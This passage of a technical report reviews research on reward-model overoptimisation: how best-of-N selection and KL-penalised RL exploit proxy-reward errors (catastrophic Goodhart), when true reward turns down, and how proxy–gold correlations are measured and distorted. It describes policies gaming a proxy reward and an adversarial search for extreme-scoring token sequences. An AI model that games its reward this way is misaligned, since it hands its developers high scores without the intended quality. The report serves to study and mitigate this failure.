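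Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence between the true reward and the error does not make harder selection lower the true reward, as long as the two are jointly normal. They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which ensures that the proxy and true reward are positively correlated. The dependence changes the size of that correlation, but the expected true reward still rises linearly with the proxy.

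Their heavy-tailed example uses errors that tend to be largest when the true reward is close to its minimum of zero, and the average true reward of the survivors instead falls to zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter, because a given large error then comes with an even lower true reward. This single constructed example shows that the weight of the tail isn't enough to predict the damage when errors depend on the true reward, but it doesn't show that lighter tails are generally more dangerous.

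El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome can be even worse. In their construction, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates. As selection gets harder, the average true reward falls without limit. Checking that a proxy is unbiased and equally noisy for good and bad answers would therefore not reveal the problem.

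The paper illustrates the danger with a simulated recommender system whose users' tastes drift towards whatever it shows them. The proxy underestimates this drift. Each candidate is a setting for how strongly the system reacts to feedback, and across 100,000 candidates the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.8. The candidate with the highest proxy reward has a true reward of 986, while the best candidate reaches 56,539. The paper cautions that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

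### Catastrophic Goodhart and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers usually try to limit such damage by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The training objective is

average proxy reward − β · KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can't noticeably raise it. The authors call this outcome, a huge proxy reward with no more true reward than before, catastrophic Goodhart.

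The policies in the proof behave normally almost all the time and very rarely give an answer with an enormous proxy score. Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for any t above 1. A policy that takes 1% of its answers from those scoring over 1,000 raises the average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.15 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. If the policy instead takes 0.001% of its answers from those scoring over a million, the gain is the same but the KL divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. If the proxy reward had an exponential tail, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 15 nats however high the threshold (own arithmetic).

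This proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both grow during training, which could still raise the true reward. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

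Best-of-N can't move towards these low-divergence policies, because N fixes how strongly it selects. A separate theorem by Kwa and colleagues covers a method closer to best-of-N, which has no KL penalty and keeps all answers with a proxy reward above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward of these answers returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. Unlike the theorem on bounded rewards, this one allows a true reward without a maximum.

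Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart, so developers could transform the proxy reward before training. This doesn't help with best-of-N, because mapping the scores into a fixed range with an increasing function preserves their order and therefore the highest-scoring response. Another option for training is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family closely related to chi-squared divergence, keep the proxy reward finite in cases where a KL penalty does not.

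### Light-tailed reward models and observed downturns

Whether heavy tails explain real downturns is an empirical question. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 outputs from the chat model Llama 7B. Starling's scores for the Llama outputs were approximately normal. Its scores for the random tokens were harder to classify, but random tokens are unlike what most language models produce.

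They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, using a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary outputs. It was so improbable that a policy using it for 1% of its answers would have moved 13 nats from the reference policy and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search therefore found no sequence that would let a policy raise its score much while staying close to the reference policy.

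This evidence about errors is indirect, because the researchers measured the tail of the proxy reward and had no true rewards to compare it with. They argue that a light-tailed proxy with a heavy-tailed error is possible but unlikely. A sample of 16,000 outputs also provides little evidence about defects rarer than one in 16,000, and both models are now old.

The finding seems to conflict with the downturns that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed errors that were independent of the true reward would have prevented them. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent. Optimising for a high error may produce answers with features that people dislike, which would make the answers with the largest errors tend to be worse. They also acknowledge that a better search might have found heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed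 errors that the open ones lacked.

Harder selection can lower the average true reward when the proxy's error depends on the true reward. For example, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2, while all other answers have no error. The correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.52. Keeping the 37% of answers with a proxy reward above 1 gives an average true reward of 0.74, but keeping the 5% with a proxy reward above 3 gives only 0.34 (own arithmetic), because nearly all of those are mediocre answers with large positive errors.

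The paper gives 0 as the limit for extreme selection in this example. It should be 1 (own calculation), because with normal errors, selection favours the best of the mediocre answers once the threshold is high enough. The argument still holds, since with independent normal errors the true reward would have risen without limit.

Real reward models make errors that depend on quality. For example, Stiennon and colleagues added a stray request for advice to summaries, which lowered the true reward but usually raised the smaller reward model's score.

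Tasks whose answers can be checked for correctness allow a more general test. If errors are independent of correctness and larger errors are always less likely, a high score can't make an answer more likely to be wrong, because a right answer needs a smaller error to reach that score. Accuracy among the top-scoring answers may then fall back towards the average but not below it. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model that Gui and colleagues tested, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than average, which suggests that the errors depend on correctness. But in four of the six, the reward model ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not, so a negative correlation already explains the failure. That leaves at most two combinations as evidence for a downturn despite a positive correlation.

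Errors that depend on the true reward don't necessarily make harder selection harmful, either. For example, suppose a reward model's score always equals the average true reward of answers with that score. The model overrates the worst answers and underrates the best, so its errors depend on the true reward, but its calibration curve always rises. Dependence is harmful when bad answers get more than their share of the very highest scores. This kind of dependence fits the evidence better than heavy tails do, but no one has directly measured the errors behind the original downturns.

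### What the correlation can and cannot determine

The correlation fixes the result of the first step of selection exactly. Setting N to 1 and 2 in the formula for V(N) gives

V(2) − V(1) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · (2u − 1) du,

which is twice the covariance between the true reward and the proxy quantile. If ρ is the correlation between these two quantities, the gain from a second candidate is ρ/√3, or about 0.58·ρ standard deviations of true reward (own arithmetic). This holds for any kind of error. A positive ρ therefore guarantees that the better-scoring of two candidates is, on average, better than a random one.

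No such guarantee exists for large N. With three candidates the weight is already 3u², and each further candidate makes the result depend on finer details of the curve near the top. ρ determines the result for larger N only if we assume a shape for the relation, such as joint normality.

Even a correlation close to 1 does not determine the limit of the true reward as selection gets harder. Shrinking every error by the same factor raises ρ towards 1, but a heavy-tailed error remains heavy-tailed, and an error that is largest for the worst answers still is, so the theorems give the same limit. Shrinking the errors does change the share of candidates affected. In the example with right and wrong answers, where ρ was 0.37, right answers were a minority among the top 0.8% of scores. With all errors a third as large, ρ is 0.76, and right answers become a minority only above a score that about one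 candidate in three billion exceeds (own arithmetic).

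## How does the strength of the correlation move the turning point?

When ρ rises because all of a proxy's errors shrink by the same factor, the true objective still falls eventually, but it starts falling at a larger N and usually falls by less. How much larger N is depends on the kind of error. Experiments with language models are less direct evidence, because reward models with a higher correlation tend to differ in other ways too.

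### Simulations at six correlations

The most direct test is a set of simulations by Gui and colleagues. They drew true rewards from a uniform distribution with a standard deviation of 1, added random errors, and scaled the errors to make ρ equal 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95. They tested nine kinds of error at each value of ρ, for 54 combinations in all. For each combination, they simulated best-of-N up to N = 512 on 20,000 sets of candidates.

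Neither normal nor Laplace errors produced a downturn. Student t errors have heavier tails the fewer degrees of freedom they have. With 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, they produced a downturn at every correlation, even ρ = 0.95. With 10 degrees of freedom, no downturn was clear enough to count, and with 30, the true reward was still rising at N = 512.

In theory, the last two cases must also turn down, but much later. For large N, the advantage over a random choice shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At N = 512, this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30.

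In 12 further combinations, the errors were normally distributed but their spread depended on the true reward. When the best answers had the largest errors, the true reward was highest at N = 512 for all six correlations. When the worst answers had the largest errors, about seven times as large as those of the best answers (own arithmetic), the true reward peaked and then fell in four of the six combinations. The table shows peaks from both sets of simulations, with each fall measured in standard deviations of true reward.

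| Kind of error | ρ | N at the peak | Fall from the peak to N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student t, 2.5 degrees of freedom | 0.5 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Student t, 2.5 degrees of freedom | 0.95 | 32 | 0.30 |
| Student t, 6 degrees of freedom | 0.95 | 128 | 0.02 |
| Normal, largest for bad answers | 0.5 | 4 | 1.94 |
| Normal, largest for bad answers | 0.6 | 6 | between 0.60 and 1.94 |
| Normal, largest for bad answers | 0.7 | 12 | between 0.60 and 1.94 |
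| Normal, largest for bad answers | 0.8 | 32 | 0.60 |
| Normal, largest for bad answers | 0.9 and 0.95 | no downturn up to 512 | – |

Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the standard deviation of the errors from 1.73 to 0.33, a factor of five (own arithmetic). With the heaviest tails, this moved the peak only from 12 candidates to 32. Lightening the tails from 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, with ρ still at 0.95, moved the peak further, from 32 to 128, and almost removed the fall after it.

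Raising the correlation postponed the downturn much more when the errors were normal and largest for bad answers than when they were heavy-tailed. In the normal case, the peak moved from 4 candidates at ρ = 0.5 to 32 at ρ = 0.8, and at ρ = 0.9 it was beyond the range tested. The difference probably arises because shrinking a normal error makes very large errors far rarer, while shrinking a heavy-tailed error by some factor reduces their probability only by a power of that factor.

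At low correlations, ρ may hardly move the peak. Gui and colleagues calculated the best N for right-or-wrong answers with Student t errors on two scales, one three times the other. With three degrees of freedom, the best N was 11 on both scales, although ρ was 0.28 on the smaller scale and 0.10 on the larger (correlations calculated for this report). With five degrees of freedom, the best N stayed between 22 and 24 while ρ fell from 0.36 to 0.13. When errors are large compared with the differences between answers, the calibration curve turns down at a score about √ν times the error's scale above the average, where ν is the degrees of freedom. The share of candidates beyond that point does not depend on the scale, so the shape of the error determines where the peak is, and ρ mainly affects its height.

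The open reward models that Jinnai and colleagues compared with a stronger one had correlations of 0.32 to 0.40, below the lowest value in the simulations. For reward models like these, a better correlation may therefore move the turning point by less than the shift from 12 to 32 candidates.

The distribution of true rewards also matters. Of the 54 combinations, 24 turned down with uniform rewards, 28 with right-or-wrong rewards, and only 17 with normally distributed rewards, which have no maximum.

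### Where the scaling law of 2022 peaks

Gao and colleagues did not report correlations. They varied the size of the reward model and the amount of training data, both of which should raise ρ. For best-of-N, they fitted the gain in gold reward with the formula given earlier, d·(α − β·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. They chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it at N = 60,000.

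The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. (A caption in the paper mislabels α/(2β) as the maximum score.) Since KL is close to log N − 1, by my calculation a small change in the ratio of α to β changes the best N a lot.

| α/(2β) | KL at the peak, in nats | N at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 |
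| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 |

By the same formula, stopping at a distance that misses the peak by a fraction x loses only x² of the maximum gain. If the best N is about 1,400 and an operator stops at 147, the loss is 4%. If the best N is 147 and the operator goes on to 1,400, the loss is 6%, and going on to 60,000 would lose about a third (own arithmetic). An operator who is unsure where the peak lies can therefore choose a much smaller N, which loses little of the gain and saves most of the computing time.

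In these experiments, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward model grew. Larger reward models also reached higher gold scores. More training data had the same two effects, but the coefficients changed less regularly.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times changed almost nothing, while using 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. The number of distinct comparisons therefore mattered more than the number of training steps.

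Gao and colleagues also asked whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand selection equally well, even if one is accurate because it is larger and the other because it was trained on more data. They found weak evidence that such models do. Like a correlation, this loss measures average agreement with the gold model, so clear evidence would have meant that average agreement is enough to predict robustness, at least within one family of models.

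The size of the reference policy had little effect on the turning point. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL with a 6-billion-parameter policy as with a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger policy gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with.

For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula is d·(α − β·log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Because α was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, the turning point depended almost entirely on β, and a smaller β moved it to a larger d.

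These curves are averages over many prompts, so their turning points are a poor guide to any single prompt. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, the answer with the highest proxy score was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model also makes mistakes.

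### Fewer labels and noisier labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated this set-up with open models and added label noise. Human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so in one version the researchers reversed 25% of the gold model's labels before training the proxies. They used proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and tested best-of-N up to N = 12,500.

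One experiment with a 44-million-parameter proxy compared single reward models with the average score of five. Using the average led to no downturn when the labels were clean, but there was a downturn when they were noisy. All five models had learned from the same data, including the same wrong labels, and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the examples.

Randomly reversing labels makes a reward model worse in roughly the same way as a shortage of data. If 25% of labels are reversed, an answer that would win 60% of comparisons wins only 55% in the training data. This halves its margin over an even split from 10 percentage points to 5, so detecting the margin takes about four times as many labels (own arithmetic). With unlimited data, the model would still learn the correct order.

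Jinnai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which the same level of label noise, 25%, produced an early turning point. Dubois and colleagues ran it with AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and preference data for testing such methods, and best-of-N got worse beyond N = 16.

The most relevant language-model experiment is Jinnai and colleagues' own, because they both varied the amount of training data and measured the correlation. They trained proxies with 1 billion parameters on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples from AlpacaFarm. Their gold model had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on all 9,600 examples.

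| Training examples | Mean Spearman correlation with the gold model | Reported ± |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4,000 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The gold reward rose with N at first and then fell. Jinnai and colleagues report the decline at N above 32 for proxies with limited training data, but they don't say how far the peak moved between proxies trained on 1,000 and 4,000 examples. The experiment confirms that downturns occur at correlations in this range, but not how much a higher correlation delays them.

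The paper doesn't state what the ± values represent. If they are standard deviations across prompts, and the correlations are roughly normally distributed, I calculate that about 24% of prompts had a negative correlation with 1,000 examples, 6% with 2,000 and 5% with 4,000. If they are standard deviations across training runs, the three averages are too uncertain to rank.

Prompts with a negative correlation would not by themselves explain the downturn. If the two rewards are jointly normal within each prompt and the true reward has the same variance in every prompt, the average gain is the average correlation times m(N), which rises with N as long as the average correlation is positive. Something else must have caused the downturn, such as a few bad answers with very high proxy scores.

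The proxies also learned from examples that the gold model had seen, so shared errors may have raised the measured correlation.

### A limit that grows with the square root of log M

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the largest KL divergence that the selection may use, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

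√min(log M, K).

Their proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all possible responses suitable. The gain over the reference policy is then at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

This limit combines two arguments. First, if the reference policy is independent of the rewards, a policy within K nats of it can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good the proxy is. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about the others, so their expected reward is the average. The best possible choice is therefore the best suitable response in the comparisons. At most about 2pM of the compared responses are suitable, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

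Aouad and colleagues also show that a selector can come close to this limit by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once, which reveals the full ranking. The achievable gain then depends on log √M, which is half of log M, so for large M the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2. The gain grows at the same rate with noisy labels, although a selector may need more comparisons before this growth appears.

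For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so in this model the largest useful N grows at least as fast as √M and at most as fast as M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify between three and ten times as many candidates (own arithmetic).

The theorem predicts that the expected true reward plateaus as selection gets harder, rather than turning down. The proxy in the proof equals the expected true reward given all the comparisons, so a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, and selecting harder can't lower it. Aouad and colleagues warn that a larger K risks overoptimisation, but that can happen only if the learned proxy makes errors that the ideal proxy in the proof doesn't.

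The test of the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's peak gain was the highest gain in gold reward over all N up to 8,192, measured on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. A straight line was then fitted to these peak gains as a function of √log M, and the same was done for three other functions.

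For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, which was statistically indistinguishable from √log M. On the same test, √log M did better than log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels. When noise reversed about a third of the gold model's labels, the fits explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variance, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

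The experiment gives strong evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to √log M, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise it by 40%, and a further tenfold increase would add 9% (own arithmetic).

It also tests the mechanism only loosely. The proxies scored responses to prompts that had not appeared in the comparisons. Taken literally, the model predicts no gain for such responses, because it includes no way to learn about one response from another. The share p therefore has to represent everything that a reward model generalises from its training data. The fits also concern the height of the peak, not the N at which it occurs, and Aouad and colleagues do not report the correlation between the proxies and the gold model.

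### How often real candidate pools turn down

Most of these experiments used small or poorly trained proxies, which makes downturns easier to observe. Gui and colleagues looked for downturns in published data covering 13 reward models and five tasks (mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and following instructions). Each prompt had 32 answers generated by one of four 2024 language models.

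Only one of the 65 combinations of task and reward model met the paper's definition of a downturn. It was Eurus-7B on programming problems, where accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Eurus-7B ranked 53.7% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Another model, which ranked 51.4% correctly, also peaked at N = 2, but its loss was too uncertain to count as a downturn. With the four reward models that ranked most pairs wrongly, selection reduced accuracy from the start. One of these had 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

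This pattern is consistent with a weaker correlation moving the turning point to a smaller N. But the result for Eurus also depended on which model wrote the programs. Between the N where accuracy peaked and N = 32, accuracy fell by 1.1 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and by 17.8 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The turning point depends on both the reward model and the reference policy, so an operator who changes the policy has to measure it again.

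A second experiment comes closer to changing only the quality of the scores. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. The reward model Tulu-3 8B then scored the same answers in four ways: with the question, with the question masked, with a question from another problem, and with the answer alone.

| What the reward model received | Pairs ranked correctly | N at the peak | Fall in accuracy by N = 256 |
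|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Masked question and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 points, not significant |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 points, not significant |
| Answer alone | 58% | 4 | 6.0 points |

The peak mostly moves to a smaller N as the ranking gets worse, but only the last row shows a clear downturn. The first three curves are nearly flat at the top, so the exact positions of their peaks mean little.

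The last two rows have nearly the same accuracy at ranking pairs but behave differently. The answer-only version presented the answer as a user message instead of an assistant reply, and this unfamiliar format may have caused the errors at the top of the ranking. On the easier mathematics problems in GSM8K, the same format lowered ranking accuracy to 57%, but accuracy after selection fell by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Of the three conditions with ranking accuracy between 57% and 61%, only one therefore showed a clear downturn.

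### Why more data is not the same as a higher correlation

In the simulations, the errors shrink and nothing else changes. Training on more data may make a reward model slightly better on all answers, but it may also remove a specific defect, such as a high score for answers with a certain phrase, or cover new kinds of prompts. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so their larger datasets were also more varied.

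These changes can affect ρ and the turning point in very different proportions. Take proxy A from the earlier example, whose share of right answers rises steadily from 10% but drops back to 10% in the top 1% of scores. If b is the slope of the rise (0.8 for proxy A) and the defect covers the top share δ, the share of right answers after selection is

V(N) = 0.1 + b · N/(N+1) · (1 − δ)^(N+1).

The slope b multiplies the whole gain, so only δ can move the peak. The table shows what happens when one of them changes (own arithmetic).

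| Proxy | Spearman correlation | N at the peak | Right answers at random | Right answers at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the slope, defect in the top 1% | 0.24 | 9 or 10 | 30% | 43% |
| Proxy A | 0.43 | 9 or 10 | 49% | 75% |
| Same slope, defect in the top 0.1% | 0.46 | 31 | 50% | 85% |

Raising the correlation ρ from 0.24 to 0.43 does not move the turning point, while raising it from 0.43 to 0.46 triples the best N. If a proxy trained on more data has both a higher ρ and a later peak, the higher ρ may therefore have contributed little to the delay. To separate the effect of ρ from that of errors among the top-scoring answers, researchers would have to compare reward models that have the same ρ but differ in those errors, or shrink all of one reward model's errors evenly and track how the peak moves.

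## How is the correlation measured, and what distorts the number?

Two researchers can test the same reward model and report very different values of ρ, depending on which answers they compare and how reliable their gold labels are. A published value is hard to interpret unless you know both.

### Measuring ρ within each prompt

Best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is what matters. To measure it, an operator samples several answers per prompt from the reference policy in use, with the usual sampling settings, and scores each answer with both the proxy and the gold measure, then calculates a correlation for each prompt and averages them. Jinnai and colleagues, for example, sampled up to 128 responses per instruction and reported average Spearman correlations.

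Reports of the correlation should also include its spread across prompts. An average of 0.4 could mean that the correlation is 0.4 on every prompt, or that it is 0.8 on half of them and zero on the rest.

If both rewards are normal, the standard error of a Pearson correlation measured on n candidates is about

(1 − ρ²)/√n.

With ρ = 0.4 and 32 candidates, the standard error of the estimated correlation is 0.15, so the estimate for a single prompt can easily come out at 0.2 or 0.6. Averaging over many prompts reduces the error. Suppose the real correlation varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 200 prompts and 32 candidates each, which takes 6,400 gold labels, the standard error of the average is 0.018. Using the same number of labels on 800 prompts with eight candidates each lowers it to 0.013 (own arithmetic).

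Small groups make the estimates less accurate, however. With eight candidates, the estimates are too low by about 0.02 on average. Sampling error alone gives them a standard deviation of 0.30, which hides most of the real differences between prompts (own arithmetic).

The formula is only a guide, because real rewards aren't exactly normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found systematic departures from the normal distribution, particularly in the tails. The bootstrap doesn't assume normality. It repeatedly draws prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the average each time, and uses the spread of those averages as the margin of error. Each prompt has to be drawn with all its responses, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent.

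### How prompt difficulty inflates a pooled correlation

A common shortcut is to pool the answers to all prompts and calculate a single correlation. The table shows how this can go wrong, using invented scores for four answers to an easy prompt and four to a hard one.

| Prompt | True rewards | Proxy rewards, same order | ρ | True reward of the proxy's choice | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
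| Easy | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 8, 6, 9, 7 | 0 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Hard | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both, pooled | all eight | all eight | 0.83 | 5 on average | 5 |

Within each prompt, the proxy is uncorrelated with the true reward, and selecting by the proxy is no better on average than choosing at random. The pooled correlation is still 0.83 (own arithmetic) because both rewards are higher for the easy prompt.

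In general, the pooled correlation is

√(b_P·b_T) · ρ_between + √((1 − b_P)·(1 − b_T)) · ρ_within.

Here b_P and b_T are the shares of the variance in proxy and true reward that come from differences between prompts, and ρ_between is the correlation between the prompts' average rewards. ρ_within is the correlation between the answers' deviations from those averages, and it is the only one of the two correlations that best-of-N can use.

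The same effect distorts other statistics. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that an automatic checker's errors can look correlated just because some prompts produce more errors than others.

Pooling can also make a proxy look worse than it is. Reward scores have no natural zero, so a reward model's average score for a prompt may mean little. *Poolwise* (2026) compared reward models' average scores per prompt with average human ratings, computing each from a different half of the responses. On a set of Reddit posts, the two averages correlated at 0.00 to 0.09, while human averages from the two halves correlated with each other at 0.54. With ρ_between close to zero, the pooled correlation falls below the within-prompt one.

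The pooled correlation and the average within-question correlation can even have opposite signs. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how the length of a model's reasoning correlates with a reward, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. On one set of mathematics problems, the pooled correlation was slightly negative, while the average within-question correlation was slightly positive. Training on this reward didn't make the reasoning collapse in length, which fits the within-question figure.

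### An LLM judge that recovers a fifth of the possible gain

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how much a pooled correlation can mislead an operator. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers per prompt. Three answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores from an earlier evaluation project.

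The pooled correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.30). Selecting by the judge's score recovered only 21.0% of an ideal selector's gain over random choice. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

Differences between prompts, which are irrelevant to choosing between answers to the same prompt, made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. With these shares in the formula, within-prompt agreement contributes only 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. A judge that couldn't tell the answers to a prompt apart would still have reached 0.41 (own arithmetic).

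Under the normal baseline of ρ·m(N), the recovered share equals the within-prompt correlation, which would be 27% here, six points more than Landesberg found. The pooled correlation would have predicted 47%. Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Pooled ρ | Within-prompt ρ | Share of ideal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
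| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The within-prompt correlation predicts the recovered share to within six percentage points for every judge, whereas the pooled correlation overpredicts it by 11 to 23 points (own arithmetic). The baseline also fits mathematics problems with checkable answers, where the correlation was 0.30 and the recovery was 30%. It fails on questions from the benchmark RewardBench 2, where the correlation was 0.63 and the recovery was 87%.

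Landesberg's separate rule of thumb is that recovering 25%, 50% and 75% of the ideal gain requires within-prompt correlations of about 0.17, 0.42 and 0.76. The 0.17 figure looks too low, since the study's own judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21% of the gain.

Ties probably explain part of the gap between 27% and 21%. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. A judge that gives the lowest score to the worst of four answers but ties the other three can have a positive correlation, yet its choice among those three is random. When the judge compared two answers directly, ties became rare and recovery in best-of-2 rose from 21% to 61%, although some unusually easy pairs inflated both figures. But in a best-of-4 test on 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26% when it scored answers separately and 12% when it compared every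 pair.

If a judge gives all answers to a prompt the same score, the correlation for that prompt is undefined, and leaving the prompt out makes the judge look better than it is. Landesberg avoids this by subtracting each prompt's average from both scores and calculating one correlation over all the deviations. This gives more weight to prompts whose answers differ a lot, which suits a comparison with the recovered gain because those prompts also contribute most of it.

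Calibrating the scores gives further evidence that the pooled correlation is only weakly related to how well a judge selects. Landesberg mapped each judge's scores onto the reference scale without changing their order. This raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but hardly changed recovery.

Even a within-prompt correlation can mislead if the candidates differ from those in use. Landesberg's data included a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Including these answers raised the pooled correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67% because the judge easily spotted them, but the judge was no better at choosing among the other four.

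The main test also mixed answers from different models and system prompts, whereas best-of-N normally uses one model and one system prompt. A small test on 24 prompts, with fresh samples from a single model, gave a pooled correlation of 0.70, a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2%. If recovery varies between prompts as much as it did in the main test, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points (own arithmetic), so the 2% recovery is compatible with the baseline.

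### Noise in the gold labels

Suppose that, because raters disagree, a gold label equals the true reward plus independent noise. The noise doesn't change the covariance with the proxy, but it increases the label's standard deviation, so the correlation falls. If reliability is the share of the labels' variance that comes from the true reward, then

measured ρ = ρ · √reliability.

Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses this by dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts how safe a place looks in an image. The predictions correlated at 0.262 with the average human rating. The square root of the average rating's reliability was 0.737, so the corrected correlation is 0.262/0.737 = 0.355. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, so even a perfect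 predictor would correlate with it at no more than 0.37 (own arithmetic).

The full version of Spearman's formula also corrects for noise in the other variable, here the proxy. This correction would be a mistake for best-of-N, because the operator selects by the noisy proxy scores, and their noise reduces the actual gain.

Estimating reliability requires at least two ratings for some of the answers. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used data in which several people had rated each item. When they tested one rater's scores as a proxy, they used the average of the other raters' scores as the gold measure, so that no rating counted toward both. When raters disagree more about some answers than others, the method in Cumlin's *Rho-Perfect* (2026) can be used to estimate the highest correlation that a perfect predictor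 could reach.

The reliability must also be measured within prompts. In Landesberg's data, only 19% of the variance in the reference scores lay within prompts. Suppose noise made up 10 of those 19 percentage points. The pooled reliability would be 0.90, but the within-prompt reliability would be 9/19, or 0.47. Correcting the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 with the pooled reliability would give 0.28, while the within-prompt reliability would give the right answer, 0.39 (own arithmetic).

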